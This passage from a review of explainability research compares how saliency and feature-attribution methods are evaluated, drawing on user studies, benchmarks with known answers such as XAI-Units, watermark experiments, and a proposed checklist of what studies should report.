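Optimising the whole curve can also give a worse choice at a particular budget. Suppose features 1 and 2 give an output of 1 together but 0 on their own, while any set with feature 3 but not both of the others gives 0.6. The order 3, 1, 2 produces outputs of 0.6, 0.6 and 1, an average of 0.73 over the three budgets. The order 1, 2, 3 produces 0, 1 and 1, an average of 0.67. The first order has the higher average, but someone who can reveal only two features should reveal 1 and 2. No single order is best at every budget, because the best pair doesn't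 contain the best single feature.

### Opinions, tasks and metrics

Such metrics can be unreliable. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) measured the metrics' reliability as one would for a psychological test. For example, if two metrics both measure faithfulness, maps that score well on one should tend to score well on the other. The researchers found that results depend on the value that replaces removed pixels, the number of steps in which the test removes them, and whether it starts with the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring pixels.

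One can also rank the methods separately on each image and measure how well the rankings agree, an approach that *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) discusses. If method A beats method B on 55% of 10,000 images, A's win rate is ten standard errors above 50%, yet B still scores higher on 45% of the images. But a metric can give consistent results and still measure the wrong thing, as the insertion test shows.

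In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared metrics with people's opinions and performance. They showed maps from Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME to 166 information technology graduates. For each of 12 kinds of object, participants saw three photographs with their maps and estimated how often ResNet50 classified such photographs correctly. They then predicted whether it would classify each of six more photographs correctly.

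| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided backprop. | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the maps, out of 5 | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Error in estimated accuracy, in points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions for single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |

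Satisfaction and trust didn't differ significantly. Participants estimated accuracy best with Grad-CAM, although its lead over guided backpropagation was only 2.2 points (interval 0.2 to 4.2). Guided backpropagation did best on four of the seven metrics. It came first on deletion and last on insertion, even though both are supposed to measure faithfulness. (It may deserve a fifth win. Kares and colleagues count a low sparseness score as better, but the usual measure is a Gini index, on which a high score means a more concentrated map.)

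Nobody in this study worked without a map, so the results can't show whether Grad-CAM helped people or the other maps hindered them. The disagreement fits the fraud-review study, where the best insertion scores came with the worst clarity ratings. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of research on saliency maps, also warns that which of two methods is better can depend on whether researchers measure performance or ask for opinions. DeepSHAP and guided backpropagation did well in all three Connect Four tests, but those tests are much more alike than a questionnaire and a deletion curve.

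### Tests with known answers

A benchmark can avoid replacement values and volunteers if its designer knows which features matter. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small networks by hand so that each shows one kind of behaviour. In the interaction test, a category determines another feature's weight. In the conflict test, one feature can cancel another's effect. The researchers also trained ordinary networks on the same data. The table gives each method's squared error against the expected attribution.

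| Method | Interaction, built by hand | Interaction, trained | Conflict, built by hand | Conflict, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.089 | 0.175 | 0.061 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.084 | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.128 | 0.131 | 0.470 | 0.574 |

On the hand-built networks, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients are perfect on interactions, while sampled Shapley values do better on conflicts. On the trained networks, all three perform about equally well in both tests. KernelSHAP and the sampling method estimate the same Shapley values, so the large gap between them is probably due to estimation error. A benchmark like this tests a particular implementation and its settings, which can be useful because it can reveal software faults. One test exposed a fault in a popular library's version of DeepLIFT, and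 correcting it reduced the error from 62.9 to zero.

Lee and colleagues calculate the expected attributions in XAI-Units by replacing inputs with a reference value, usually zero, so these attributions again depend on the choice of replacement value. This also means that a method can score lower for dividing an interaction differently, even if its attributions correctly reflect what the network computes.

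*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) tested five methods on three artificial tasks, each with 20 features, of which five or six were relevant. Katakam's own method, AGOP-IxG, adjusts gradient times input to emphasise the directions in which the model's output varied most across the training data. The first three columns below give the share of the truly most important features that each method ranked at the top. Random choice would score 0.25 on the first two tasks and 0.30 on the third. The last two columns come from remove-and-retrain tests on real data, where lower is better.

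| Method | Linear | Sparse | Interaction | Incomes | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.895 | 0.514 | 0.521 | 0.4005 | 0.3787 |
| LIME | 0.915 | 0.423 | 0.367 | 0.3951 | 0.3743 |
| SHAP | 0.801 | 0.515 | 0.478 | 0.3974 | 0.3755 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.685 | 0.441 | 0.463 | 0.3940 | 0.3813 |
| Gradient times input | 0.643 | 0.440 | 0.467 | 0.3942 | 0.3834 |

No method ranks first on every task. LIME is first on the linear task and last on the other two artificial tasks. Integrated gradients and gradient times input are the best two on the income data and the worst two on the credit data, although all five methods score similarly on both.

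The answer key favours some methods over others. For the two nonlinear tasks, Katakam defines the correct attribution as gradient times input on the formula that generated the data. One formula includes the square of a feature with mean 0 and variance 1. When that feature equals 1, its score in the key is 2, but its exact Shapley value is 1² − 1 = 0. SHAP can therefore lose points for a correct calculation. The same features are also irrelevant in every case, which helps a method that uses the whole training set to filter them out.

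Ties may distort the key too. Each class in the sparse task depends on only two or three features, but the test compares the top five features. If the key uses the formula for one class, as it does in the linear task, features tied at zero must fill the remaining places. This would explain why no method scored much above 0.5.

### When the model doesn't use the planted feature

An attribution should describe the model, so checking it against an answer planted in the data can be misleading. Baer and colleagues point out that a model can be highly accurate on data with a planted feature without relying on that feature. In Lee and colleagues' images of shapes on textured backgrounds, DeepLIFT placed 94% of its attribution on the shape when each background appeared equally often with every shape. When some backgrounds usually went with particular shapes, the figure fell to 52%, because the network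 had learned to use the background. A test that counts only the shape as correct would penalise DeepLIFT for attributing part of the prediction to the background.

Models can also use features that the designer meant to be irrelevant. Katakam's networks reached 100% accuracy on training data with noisy labels, so they must have memorised some of the noise, possibly with the help of the irrelevant features. Katakam leaves out misclassified cases because the model may have used other features in them, but the model may also have used those features in cases it classified correctly.

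In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) checked what their networks had learned. They trained classifiers on three versions of a set of cat and dog photographs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. Networks trained on the first version clearly used the watermark. Their area under the ROC curve was 0.92 on similar images but 0.79 on images where the watermark was equally common for cats and dogs.

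The attributions barely reflected this difference. The researchers tested five methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of LRP, and measured how much importance each assigned to the watermark's area compared with the rest of the image. Whether a test image had a watermark explained 45–67% of the variation in this measure. Whether the watermark had been informative in training, rather than equally common in both classes, explained only 2–3%. Even for networks trained without watermarks, the methods assigned the watermark's area about twice the average importance, and an edge detector that ignores the network produced similar maps.

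Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions mostly follow visual salience. Brightness seems to be part of the reason. When they reversed the colour coding so that dark pixels had high values, three of the five methods no longer gave the watermark extra importance in most settings. They go too far in suggesting that what the model learned hardly matters, since a network can respond to an uninformative or new watermark. They also used only one type of network. Still, the result is a serious problem for planted-answer tests, because a method can find the planted feature without revealing anything about the model if that feature is the brightest or sharpest thing in the image.

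Designers can reduce this problem by making planted features no more conspicuous than their surroundings and by including an edge detector among the methods. They should also remove or change the planted feature and confirm that the model's output changes. Building the network by hand gives more certainty, but the XAI-Units results show that a method's lead on such a network may disappear on a trained one.

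### What a study should report

*Saliency Cards* (Boggust, 2022) proposes a standard description for each attribution method, with ten attributes drawn from 25 papers on methods and 33 evaluations. A comparison of methods needs a similar description of the test. The table lists what that description should contain, with the Connect Four tournament as an example.

| What to report | Connect Four tournament |
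|---|---|
| Task and scoring | Winning the game, with a draw as half a win |
| Budget | The colours of half the pieces, rounded up |
| Replacement value | A special value for hidden colours, familiar from training |
| Evaluator | The same network that the methods explain, trained with up to half the colours hidden |
| Tie rule | Random choice |
| Controls | Random pieces and the full board |
| Results for each model | One trained network only |

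The evaluator's training matters because of the risk of encoding. The two controls show how much of the possible range a method covers. In Katakam's interaction task, for example, LIME's 0.367 is only slightly above the 0.30 that random choice would get. Results for each model would show that RISE lost to integrated gradients twice, despite its better average.

Researchers should choose these settings before they see the results, or report the ranking under every reasonable choice. Otherwise, a developer with 11 replacement values and two curves can pick from 22 rankings. Publishing the score for every input, method and model would also let others recompute the ranking with a different tie rule or set of entrants.
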